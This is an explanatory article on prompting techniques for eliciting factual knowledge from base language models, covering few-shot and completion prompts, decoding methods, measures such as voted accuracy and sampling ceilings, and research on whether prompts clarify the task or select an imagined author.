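# Prompting techniques for eliciting knowledge from base language models

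## Base models, prompts and what counts as knowing an answer

A base language model is a neural network trained only to continue text. The model stores many facts during this training because they help it predict the next words of documents such as encyclopedia articles and exam keys. Whether it produces a stored fact depends on the prompt, the text that a user gives it to continue. Prompting techniques for eliciting knowledge are ways of writing the prompt so that its most probable continuation is a correct answer.

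The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. During training, a program compares this prediction with the token that really came next in some document and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the real token becomes slightly more probable. To generate text, a program picks one token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $a$ of $n$ tokens after a prompt $q$ is therefore a product:

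$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The training objective rewards predicting the text that comes next, whether or not it is true, and a correct answer is only one of the things that tend to follow a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a worksheet would. On a forum, the next text might be a reply telling the poster to look it up, and on a joke page it might be a punchline. The prompt is the model's only evidence of which kind of page it is continuing.

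A base model can also answer a prompt correctly and then continue with unrelated text. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and the Gregorian calendar. Khalil and Mourad (2026) remove such text by cutting every output at the first line break in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, a study of getting facts out of openly released models without a search tool.

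An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further on instructions paired with good responses. The training objective stays the same, but developers usually score only the response tokens, and they wrap each message in special markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. A tuned model given Lambert's sentence about 2006 answered in two sentences and stopped. Most people only use models of this kind, and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, recommends them over base models for prompting in its guide *Prompt engineering*. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) gives as a reason for releasing tuned versions that a model that has not learned to answer questions is hard to judge by talking to it. Still, a base model can return more facts than its tuned version when the prompt suits it.

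### One question in four forms

Lake Victoria has an area of about 68,800 square kilometres. A user can ask a base model for this figure in at least four ways.

| Form | Prompt | Likely continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | What is the total area of Lake Victoria? | Another quiz question, a forum reply, possibly the answer |
| Few-shot question-answer list | Question: What is the total area of Bodensee? Answer: 536 square kilometres. Question: What is the total area of Lake Geneva? Answer: 580 square kilometres. Question: What is the total area of Lake Victoria? Answer: | A figure in square kilometres, then a question about a further lake |
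| Completion prompt | The total area of Lake Victoria is | A figure in some unit, or a remark that three countries share it |
| Encyclopedia entry | Lake Victoria. Lake in East Africa. Surface area: | A figure with its unit, then the next field, such as depth |

A few-shot prompt shows several solved examples before the question. The other three forms in the table show none, so they are zero-shot. Examples show the model details that a bare question leaves open, such as the unit and length of the answer, but they can also suggest a false pattern. The example lakes, Bodensee and Lake Geneva, are both under 600 square kilometres, so a model that continues the pattern may wrongly put Lake Victoria in the same range. Hugging Face's guide warns of such unintended patterns, and Khalil and Mourad guard against them by choosing five examples, one from each fifth of the range of areas in their training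 data.

A completion prompt is an unfinished text whose natural continuation is the answer. Khalil and Mourad combine it with few-shot examples. Their prompt lists finished sentences, each giving the area of one place, and ends with the unfinished sentence "The total area of Vygozero is". Vygozero is a lake in north-western Russia. Their rule is "Never ask a question", and the prompt contains no instruction either, only text in the exact form that the model should produce.

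The encyclopedia entry is a document framing, meaning wording that presents the prompt as part of a known kind of text. Like the examples, it partly serves to show the form of the answer, because a field labelled "Surface area" is usually followed by a number. It also hints that the writer looked the figure up, as encyclopedia editors do and people chatting on a forum often don't. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether that hint affects a base model's accuracy beyond the effect of the clearer format.

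### From probabilities to an answer

The same model with the same prompt can give different answers, because the program that picks the tokens can follow different rules. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that repeated runs produce a spread of answers. Temperature, written $T$, controls how wide the spread is. It reshapes each token's probability $p_i$ before the draw:

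$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the model's most probable answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that it can lead to a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct one a higher probability overall. Suppose the question is where somebody died. The model gives the first token "San" a probability of 0.5, split evenly between "San Francisco" and "San Diego", and gives "Lima", a complete answer, a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding starts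 with "San" and ends on a city with a total probability of 0.25, even though Lima has a probability of 0.4.

The exact sampling temperature doesn't seem to matter much. Khalil and Mourad used 0.7 and found that temperatures between 0.3 and 1.3 gave the same results to within noise, as long as they refitted the rule for accepting an answer. Only very low temperatures made the results worse, because 64 nearly identical samples carry no more information than one.

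### Three senses of knowing

"The model knows the area of Lake Victoria" can mean three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Knowing an answer can mean that the model outputs it under some fixed prompt. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) reports this as the most common definition, under which a model has a piece of knowledge if it correctly answers the corresponding question. This test is easy to run and score, but Gekhman and colleagues argue that outputs vary with the phrasing of the question and the decoding rule, so it is unclear which output should count. A wrong answer may be due to the prompt rather than a lack of knowledge in the model.

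Knowing an answer can also mean that the right answer appears somewhere among many samples. This test depends less on having a good prompt, but a model can pass it by luck. Fifty samples on a yes-or-no question will almost always include the right answer, whatever the model has stored. Even with numerical questions, a scorer that accepts anything within 5% of the true value will accept some lucky guesses if the samples vary widely enough. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the problem by using only facts that are hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author.

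Lastly, knowing an answer can mean that someone can read it from the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that the model computes between input and output. Gekhman and colleagues defined a model's degree of knowledge of a question by pairing every correct candidate answer with every incorrect one and taking the fraction of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Two correct phrasings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a method that orders five of them correctly scores 5/6. The scoring method can be external, using only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, or internal, using any of its internal states.

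They tested this on about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and had another language model mark them. They then trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from the internal states. The internal method measured more knowledge than any external one in all three models. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the true answer to the candidates by hand, the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate for 9% of the questions, although the model had never produced it.

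So a model can fail the sampling test badly and still pass the internal one. However, the classifier only has to recognise a correct answer it is given, which is easier than producing one, so it is reasonable to doubt that this counts as knowing. All three models were also instruction-tuned, so we can't assume that the 9% and 40% figures hold for base models.

The choice between senses of "knowing" matters most for claims that a model underreports what it knows. A model underreports when it gives a wrong or vague answer, or none, under one prompt even though another test shows that the same weights hold the right answer. Without that other test, we can't distinguish underreporting from not knowing the answer.

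### Voted accuracy and the sampling ceiling

Two measures turn repeated sampling into scores. Voted accuracy is the share of questions for which the most frequent answer is correct. The sampling ceiling is the share for which at least one sample is correct. Here is an invented example with four lakes and ten samples for each.

| Lake | True area (km²) | Ten samples | Most frequent answer correct? | Correct answer present? |
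|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 six times, 50 three times, 900 once | Yes | Yes |
| B | 1,200 | 2,000 seven times, 1,200 twice, 300 once | No | Yes |
| C | 80 | 150 five times, 40 three times, 600 twice | No | No |
| D | 9,000 | 9,000 four times, 7,000 three times, 12,000 three times | Yes | Yes |

Voted accuracy is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and the ceiling is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Of the 40 samples, 12 are correct, so drawing one sample per lake would give the right answer 30% of the time on average. Voting helps with lake D, where the right answer wins with fewer than half the votes because the wrong votes are split. It doesn't help with lake B, where the most common answer is wrong.

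Real samples of a number rarely match exactly, so Khalil and Mourad count two figures as votes for the same answer if they are within 5% of each other, and take the median of the largest cluster as the final answer. They treat the ceiling as an upper limit on any rule for picking among the samples, since no rule can pick an answer that was not sampled. The ceiling applies only to a particular prompt and number of samples. Drawing a hundred samples per lake instead of ten can raise it, partly through luck, but cannot lower it, so two ceilings are comparable only when the sample counts match.

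### Base checkpoints in 2026

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training. It is no longer safe to assume that a "base checkpoint" has seen little but ordinary documents, because many developers now add a mid-training stage between the long first phase of pretraining and the later tuning. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this stage keeps the next-token objective but changes the data to a mix of good general text, question-answer pairs and instruction data. The survey cites experiments in which instruction data at about 1% of the training samples markedly reduced the instruction tuning that a model needed afterwards. *OctoThinker* (2025), which tested a mix of 89 parts web text to 10 parts worked reasoning and 1 part instructions, says that including such data in earlier training is increasingly common.

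The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes a model released as a base model whose mid-training mix contains 100 billion tokens. About 5% of them come from Flan, a large collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions, and another 1.1% come from a dataset built for instruction tuning. The mix also contains several sets of step-by-step reasoning written by other models. A base model trained on this mix has seen millions of questions followed immediately by answers, so it is unlikely to continue a bare question the way a model from 2020 would.

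Some developers have started to market base models by whether they have seen instruction data. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, which announces a 400-billion-parameter model, describes two checkpoints from before the chat stage. "Base" comes after the full 17 trillion training tokens. "TrueBase" comes from the same run after 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data and before the annealing phase, in which developers shrink the size of each weight update. The model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, says that "Base" also comes before any instruction tuning. Both descriptions can be accurate because training can include instruction data before the separate instruction-tuning stage, so "untuned" is a matter of degree. Comparing the two checkpoints would not isolate the effect of instruction data, since "Base" has also seen 7 trillion more tokens.

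Most researchers cannot run a base model as large as Llama 3.1 405B on their own hardware, so findings that rest on it become hard to check when a host drops it. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how winning or losing money would feel, and ran Llama 3.1 405B base through a commercial gateway on 3 February 2026. The provider had withdrawn the model by their main data collection in June, so they could not repeat the run with their corrected prompts and had to report the base-model result as preliminary.

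### What a prompt might be doing

Researchers have explained the effect of prompts on base models in three ways. One view is that the model can already do the task and the prompt only has to make clear which task it is. Another is that the prompt determines which writers the model imitates. On this view, the model predicts a mixture of the writers who might have produced the text so far, so its answers are as good or as bad as theirs would be. A more sceptical view is that comparisons between prompts prove less than they seem to, because a wording can score best by favouring answers that are common in the test, or because somebody tried enough wordings.

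These views imply different results for a prompt that states the task clearly but in the voice of someone who knows little about the subject. Accuracy should hold up if only clarity matters, but if the prompt selects the kind of author the model imitates, the model should answer fewer questions correctly than its knowledge allows. The sceptic would want to see any drop repeated with other wordings and new questions before drawing conclusions from it.

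## The view that a prompt must make the task clear

Some researchers think that a prompt only has to make the task clear, and that many wrong answers come from prompts that left it unclear. Their main evidence is that new prompts have greatly raised the scores of unchanged models, even though the prompts did not contain the tested facts.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

The oldest results come from BERT, which Google released in 2018. Google trained it to restore missing words anywhere in a sentence from the text on both sides, so a prompt for BERT is a sentence with a blank. This training also means that BERT is not strictly a base model.

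Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, introduced a test called LAMA that turns facts into such sentences. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Obama, "born in" and Hawaii. Every relation has one handwritten template, such as "x was born in y". The tester puts the subject in place of x and leaves y blank. If $t_r$ is the template for relation $r$ and $V$ is the vocabulary, the model's answer is the most probable word for the blank:

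$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y' \in V} P(y' \mid x, t_r)$$

In LAMA, a fact counts as known if the model's top prediction for the missing word matches the recorded object. The main part of LAMA covers 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each, and every answer is a single token. BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard versions of BERT, averages 31.1%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0%.

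Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, argued that the 31.1% was only a lower bound. BERT may have learned a fact from a sentence worded differently from the template, so a wrong answer under one template doesn't show that the fact is missing. In their example, BERT's top answer for "DirectX is developed by" was Intel, but changing "developed" to "created" made the correct answer, Microsoft, come first by a narrow margin.

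"How Can We Know What Language Models Know?" generates new templates in two ways. The first method searches Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, and keeps the words in between. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "x was born in y". In "The capital of France is Paris", the useful words come before the subject, so the method uses a grammatical parser to find the phrase that connects the two names, which gives "capital of x is y". The second method translates an existing template into seven German versions, and translates each of those back into seven English versions. It then ranks the resulting rewordings, of which there are up to 49, by the probability the translation models assign to the round trip.

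They then scored the templates on a separate set of facts. The table shows the best accuracy for each way of using them.

| How the templates were used | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| One handwritten template per relation | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single template per relation | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Weighted combination of templates | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Correct if any template gives the answer | 52.6% | 56.1% |

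The weighted combination scores each candidate answer by $\sum_i w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i)$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and come from the training facts. It gained 8.5 points on BERT-base without changing the model. The last row is like a sampling ceiling, with templates in place of samples, so it too includes some answers that are correct by chance.

The largest gains came where the handwritten template was grammatically awkward or used unusual words. Replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" raised accuracy on that relation by 60 points, and replacing "x is a subclass of y" with "x is a type of y" raised accuracy on another by 22.7 points. Both results fit the view that familiar wording makes the task clearer.

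Some single-word changes had large effects too. For an item's country of origin, "x was made in y" beat "x was created in y" by 10.8 points. Clarity could explain this too, because "was created in" often comes before a year and "made in" usually comes before a country. It is harder to explain why "x plays at y position" beat "x plays in y position" by 23.2 points, since both wordings make it clear that the answer is a position. Jiang and colleagues took such cases as a sign that models are brittle.

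The better templates also worked on other models, which suggests that their success wasn't due only to quirks in one model. The weights that Jiang and colleagues fitted on BERT-large scored 40.1% on BERT-base, slightly more than BERT-base's own weights. Moving weights from BERT to ERNIE, a model with added information about named entities, lowered accuracy from 43.8% to 40.5%, still well above the 32.1% that ERNIE scored with handwritten templates.

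Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, no longer required the prompt to be a sentence. Their prompts consist of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank. A program searches for triggers that make the right answers as probable as possible across many facts of the same relation:

1. It starts with placeholders in all the trigger positions.
2. For one position, it computes the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer, which shows how that probability responds to small changes in the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. It then ranks every token $w$ in the vocabulary by $e_w^{\top} \nabla \log P(y \mid \text{prompt})$, where $e_w$ is the embedding of $w$. A high value means that swapping in $w$ should help.
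3. Because this is only an estimate, it runs the model with each of the top-ranked tokens and keeps the one that works best.
4. It repeats these steps and returns the prompt with the best result on facts that it did not use in the search.

The search used up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of which were in the test. Shin and colleagues also banned proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training facts, so that common answers could not end up in the prompt. With seven triggers, BERT-base scored 43.3%, about 12 points more than with the handwritten templates and about 4 more than with Jiang and colleagues' weighted combination.

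For the position that an athlete plays, the triggers were "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". Most of these words relate to sport, so the prompt may make clear what kind of answer belongs in the blank even though it is gibberish. Results for single relations also suggest the search helped most where the handwritten template was unclear. "x plays y music" scored 0.75%, and the searched prompt scored 55.42%. "x is the capital of y", which is hard to misunderstand, scored 73.93%, and the search lowered this to 40.17%. However, Shin and colleagues concede that their prompts often just make the most common answer more probable, so some of the 12 points may not come from recalled facts.

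These methods also work on base models as long as the blank is at the end, because a base model continues text from left to right. The mined template "y released the DirectX", where y is the blank, also led BERT to predict Microsoft, but it would not work as a completion prompt.

### GPT-3 and question-answer examples

The best-known few-shot results are for GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it on three sets of factual questions without further training or documents to consult.

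| Question set | Example question | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | "Nude Descending A Staircase" is perhaps the most famous painting by which 20th century artist? | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Natural Questions | Who played tess on touched by an angel? | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| WebQuestions | What school did burne hogarth establish? | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |

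The examples doubled the score on Natural Questions and nearly tripled it on WebQuestions. They could hardly have supplied the missing facts, because a solved question about a painter doesn't reveal who played Tess. Apart from some better guessing, the extra correct answers must have come from the weights. GPT-3 with examples even beat T5-11B on TriviaQA (71.2% against 50.1%) and WebQuestions (41.5% against 37.4%), though T5-11B had been trained further on those question sets. This is probably the strongest evidence that a question without examples can fail to elicit much of what a base model knows.

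TriviaQA gained only 7 points. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions or answers in the other two sets are written in a style that was rare in GPT-3's training data, so it had more to learn from the examples. TriviaQA is also lenient about form. For the question about the painting, it accepts "Duchamp", "Marcel du Champ" and even "R. Mutt", a pseudonym of the artist. By contrast, the target answer that Brown and colleagues give for the question about Tess is the actress's birth name with her dates of birth and death, followed by her stage name, a format that nobody could infer from the question.

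*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) raises another possibility, that GPT-3 had already seen most of the TriviaQA test questions and answers in its training data. That would explain a high score without examples, but the paper conjectures this without measuring it.

DeepMind found a similar effect in Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), one example raised Gopher's score on Natural Questions from 10.1% to 20.1%. For the smallest model in the family, which has 44 million parameters, the score rose from 0.0% to 0.1%. The small model may have gained so little because it lacked the facts, but small models are also worse at using examples.

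GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, show this. Without examples, the prompt doesn't indicate that the next word must end the sentence, so a base model spreads probability over words that would continue it. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages with a blank at the end, followed by an arrow and the missing word. With several such examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, but the same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points. A single example also lowered GPT-3's accuracy, to 72.5%, perhaps because one example is not enough to establish the pattern.

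### How to build a few-shot question-answer prompt

Brown and colleagues drew a new random set of examples from the training questions for each test question. They separated the examples with one or two line breaks, labelled each question "Q:" and each answer "A:", and ended the prompt with the test question and an "A:" for the model to complete. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, enough for 10 to 100 examples depending on their length. More examples usually helped, but not always, so where possible they tried several numbers on a separate set of development questions and used the best one for the test. Choosing the number on the test questions would have inflated the scores. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) describes a similar prompt for LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, with 32 question-answer pairs from TriviaQA.

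The answers in 32 random examples will usually vary about as much as the answers to the real questions. The answers in five random examples may not, so it is better to choose a set that small for variety, as Khalil and Mourad did with areas. If every example answer is a person's name, the model may answer a question about a place with a person's name.

The order of the examples can also matter. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that reordering the same examples could move GPT-3's accuracy on a classification task from near chance to near the best known result. The model was biased towards answers that were frequent among the examples or appeared near the end of the prompt. Drawing new examples for each question, as Brown and colleagues did, averages this effect out over a test. Someone with a single question can run it with the examples in several orders and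 take the most frequent answer.

It is also possible to correct for a bias towards particular answers. On some multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues divided the probability of each option after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:":

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{P(a \mid \text{question})}{P(a \mid \text{"Answer:"})}$$

Suppose "water" has a probability of 0.06 after the question and 0.03 after "Answer:" alone, while "argon" has 0.02 and 0.001. Water is more probable, but its score is 2 and argon's is 20, because the question raised argon's probability by a larger factor. Zhao and colleagues used a related correction. They measured the model's bias on an input without content, such as "N/A", and rescaled the probabilities to cancel it. They also applied this to open tasks, including LAMA, by rescaling the probabilities of the first token over the whole vocabulary.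 Dividing by the probability after "Answer:" requires a list of candidate answers, which an open question doesn't have, though one could use sampled answers instead.

The example answers also show how long an answer should be, so they should contain only what the real answer should contain. However, *Scaling Language Models* reports that Gopher tended to add information despite the examples, and that the scoring rule marked many of its correct answers as wrong.

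The program also needs a rule for where the answer ends. *Conformal Language Modeling* keeps the text up to the first line break, comma or full stop. A scoring program then converts it to lower case, removes articles and punctuation, and looks for an exact match. The cutting rule works for most names, but it would cut "68,800 square kilometres" to "68" and "St. Louis" to "St". For numbers, it is safer to put each example on its own line and cut only at the line break, as Khalil and Mourad do.

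Finally, the user has to choose a decoding method. For free-form answers, Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the most promising partial answers at each step (four in their case). In the earlier example about the place of death, beam search would keep both "Lima" and "San" and then prefer "Lima".

### What the examples contribute

Brown and colleagues called GPT-3 a few-shot learner, which suggests that it learns the task from the examples. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the examples mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned. A few translated sentences can't teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after being given them must have learned French in training. If that is right, a prompt that identifies the task in some other way should work as well without examples.

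They tested this on French-to-English translation with Babbage and Curie, two smaller models that OpenAI offered through its API. Their "simple colon" prompt puts the source sentence after the label "French:" and leaves the label "English:" blank on the next line. Another prompt introduces the sentence and adds that a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

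| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of Brown and colleagues | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Format of Brown and colleagues | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Ten examples added more than 9 points on each model in the format of Brown and colleagues, but only 0.6 points on Babbage and 0.1 on Curie with the simple colon prompt. So the examples added almost nothing once the labels had made the task clear. Praising the translator raised Babbage's score by 3 points and slightly lowered Curie's, which gives little support to the idea that a prompt needs to describe an expert.

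Reynolds and McDonell looked at the failures and found that the original prompt without examples often produced no translation. Instead, the model wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in. They expected that excluding these cases would shrink or close the gap between prompts with and without examples. They recommended that benchmarks report scores both including and excluding these cases, but they did not do the calculation themselves.

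A single example made the colon prompt worse by more than 5 points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the outputs that the model had treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story. A text with ten examples is much less likely to be a story.

Reynolds and McDonell's small experiment covers one task, and its comparison of formats depends on their own reruns of the original prompts, most of which scored below the published figures for reasons they couldn't establish. Brown and colleagues had reported 38.3 with 64 examples for the model that Reynolds and McDonell took to be Curie, higher than any score in the table, but Reynolds and McDonell could not run that many examples. They also wrote that simple changes in format would improve many of GPT-3's weak results on question answering, but gave no figures for this.

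Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave a mathematical version of a similar idea. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept that stays the same throughout, such as its topic and format. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. If $\theta$ stands for the concept, the probability of an answer $a$ after a prompt $q$ is

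$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{\theta} P(a \mid q, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid q)$$

An invented example shows what this implies. Suppose that after a bare question, a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to the text being a worksheet without answers, 0.20 to a page of jokes and 0.10 to an answer key. Suppose also that it would answer half the questions correctly if the answer key had a probability of 1, and none if it had a probability of 0. The model then answers correctly 5% of the time. Now suppose the prompt also includes solved examples, each with a probability of 0.01 in the worksheet, 0.1 in the page of jokes and 0.5 in the answer key.

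| Solved examples | Probability of an answer key | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 46% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 49% |

The score rises steeply at first and then levels off at 50%, the limit of what the model has stored. GPT-3's score on Natural Questions rose in a similar way, by 8.4 points with the first example and by 6.9 with all the others combined. However, the formula doesn't specify what the concept includes. If it includes how well informed the writer is, the examples also affect whose answers the model predicts, so the clarity of the task is not the only thing that matters.

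In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the right answers in the examples with random ones from the same set of options, and accuracy fell only slightly. This suggests that the examples mainly showed the possible answers, the kind of input and the format. The result also counts against the idea that models use the examples to judge how reliable the writer is, because a writer who answers at random is about as unreliable as possible. But the tasks were classification and multiple choice, where the model picks from a few options. Random answers could do more harm in open factual questions, where the prompt does not list the options.

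### Base models in 2026

GPT-3 and Gopher are old models, and the training data for base models now often includes many question-answer pairs, as the data mix for Olmo 3 shows. If examples in the prompt only make the task clear, models trained on such data should need them less.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight recent base models with and without examples in the prompt. The table gives their results on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. The examples included worked reasoning, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 20 outputs was correct.

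| Base model | No examples | Eight examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50% | 83.25% | −3.25 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.50% | 93.25% | +6.75 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.71% | 73.92% | +17.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65% | 92.95% | −4.70 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72% | 96.21% | −1.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.82% | 95.37% | +4.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59% | 97.12% | +0.53 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.86% | 97.88% | −0.98 |

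Four of the eight models did worse with examples, including all three Qwen models. The two Llama models improved, and the smaller one, which started with the lowest score, gained the most. This may be because some developers include more worked mathematics in their training data than others, so their models treat a bare problem as something to solve.

The method also reduced how much examples could help. To get 20 different outputs, Munjal and colleagues started one from each of the 20 most probable first tokens and continued it greedily, so a model could pass even if most of its outputs began badly. They then used a small language model to pick out the final answer, so an untidy format mattered little. Examples would probably have helped more with one output per problem and strict matching.

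They also tested the models on MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 medical calculations. One worked example raised the scores of six models and lowered those of two. These figures may contain errors, because the scores listed for Qwen3-0.6B with an example are identical in every category to those for Qwen3-8B without one. A worked example can also supply a formula the model did not know, so an improvement on MedCalc is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than GPT-3's improvement on Natural Questions.

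Both tests measure calculation, and recall may behave differently. A model can't produce an actress's name by reasoning if it hasn't stored the name, and its 20 outputs may all be wrong in the same way. So the mixed results on GSM8K give reason to doubt that examples would still double a base model's score on factual questions, but they don't show that examples no longer help with recall.

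## The view that a prompt selects an author

Some researchers think a model infers from the prompt what kind of person is writing, as well as the task and the format, and then predicts what that person would write next in that kind of document. If they are right, even a perfectly clear prompt can lead to a wrong answer, because people who understand a question often get it wrong.

### A mixture of possible authors

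Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this view into a formula. They study how well language models can stand in for human speakers in dialogue, and they treat a base model as a mixture of all the people who might be speaking. Their formula is an integral over the speaker's possible states, such as emotions, beliefs and goals. With a finite list of possible authors $z$, it becomes a sum:

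$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid c)\, P(a \mid c, z)$$

Here $c$ is the context and $a$ is a continuation. The formula weights the probability that each author would write $a$ by how probable that author is given $c$. It has the same form as Xie and colleagues' formula, with the author in place of the unspecified concept.

Suppose there are only two kinds of author. An informed author gives the true answer to some question 90% of the time, and an uninformed one gives it 30% of the time.

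| Probability that the author is informed | Calculation | Probability of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 | 36% |

The three rows use the same model weights and differ only in context. By Bayes' rule, new context raises the probability of an informed author from 0.6 to 0.9 if informed authors are six times as likely as uninformed ones to write it. If uninformed authors are 13.5 times as likely to write it, the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Words that both groups use equally often don't change the probability, even if they sound impressive.

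Lowering the probability of the true answer doesn't always change which answer is most probable. Suppose that 60% of uninformed authors give the same false answer, and that 5% of informed authors give it too. In the last row of the table, this false answer has a probability of 54.5%, compared with 36% for the true one. The true answer becomes more probable than the false one when the probability of an informed author exceeds about 0.26. If the uninformed authors' mistakes were spread over many different answers, the true answer would be the most probable in every row.

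The author view therefore predicts the largest effects on questions with a popular wrong answer. When a model gives such an answer because people often write it, researchers call it an imitative falsehood. Selecting the author should make no difference for a fact that informed and uninformed people get right equally often. The formula also assumes that a model that has stored a fact can still predict what someone who doesn't know it would write, which may be difficult.

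Kang and colleagues argue that ordinary training should produce such a mixture. Training fits the model's predictions as closely as possible to text that people wrote, so with enough representative data the model should match the whole range of human writers. They tested this on conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and people's chats with AI assistants. A model that has learned how people write should assign about the same probability per token to real human replies as to its own samples.

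Kang and colleagues compared seven base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The base models gave human replies nearly the same probability as their own outputs, while the tuned models gave their own outputs a very high probability and human replies a much lower one. Their explanation is that developers tune models to have one consistent voice, so the personality part of $z$ hardly depends on the context any more. Prompts that select an author should therefore work better on base models. However, the comparison measured how closely the models matched human conversation, and a model can match it closely while repeating all the factual errors people make.

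### How a model could learn who is writing

Training documents rarely describe what their authors know, but a model can learn to infer this because doing so improves its predictions. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a sentence that begins to present the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, which hardly anyone believes. To predict the rest of the sentence well, a model has to predict what else somebody with this belief would think, so a correct statement about plant biology would be a poor prediction.

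Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors a different set, and O-type authors everything in both sets, including the contradictions. One author writes each article, and nothing in the article identifies the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small LSTM, an older design than the one used in current language models, to predict the next token. The LSTM was a base model in the sense that it had learned only to continue text.

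The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but most of the network's articles did not mix the two sets of beliefs. Of all the articles it generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author, close to the equal shares in the training data. Andreas then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. It identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles. When he set the network's initial state to the average state for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

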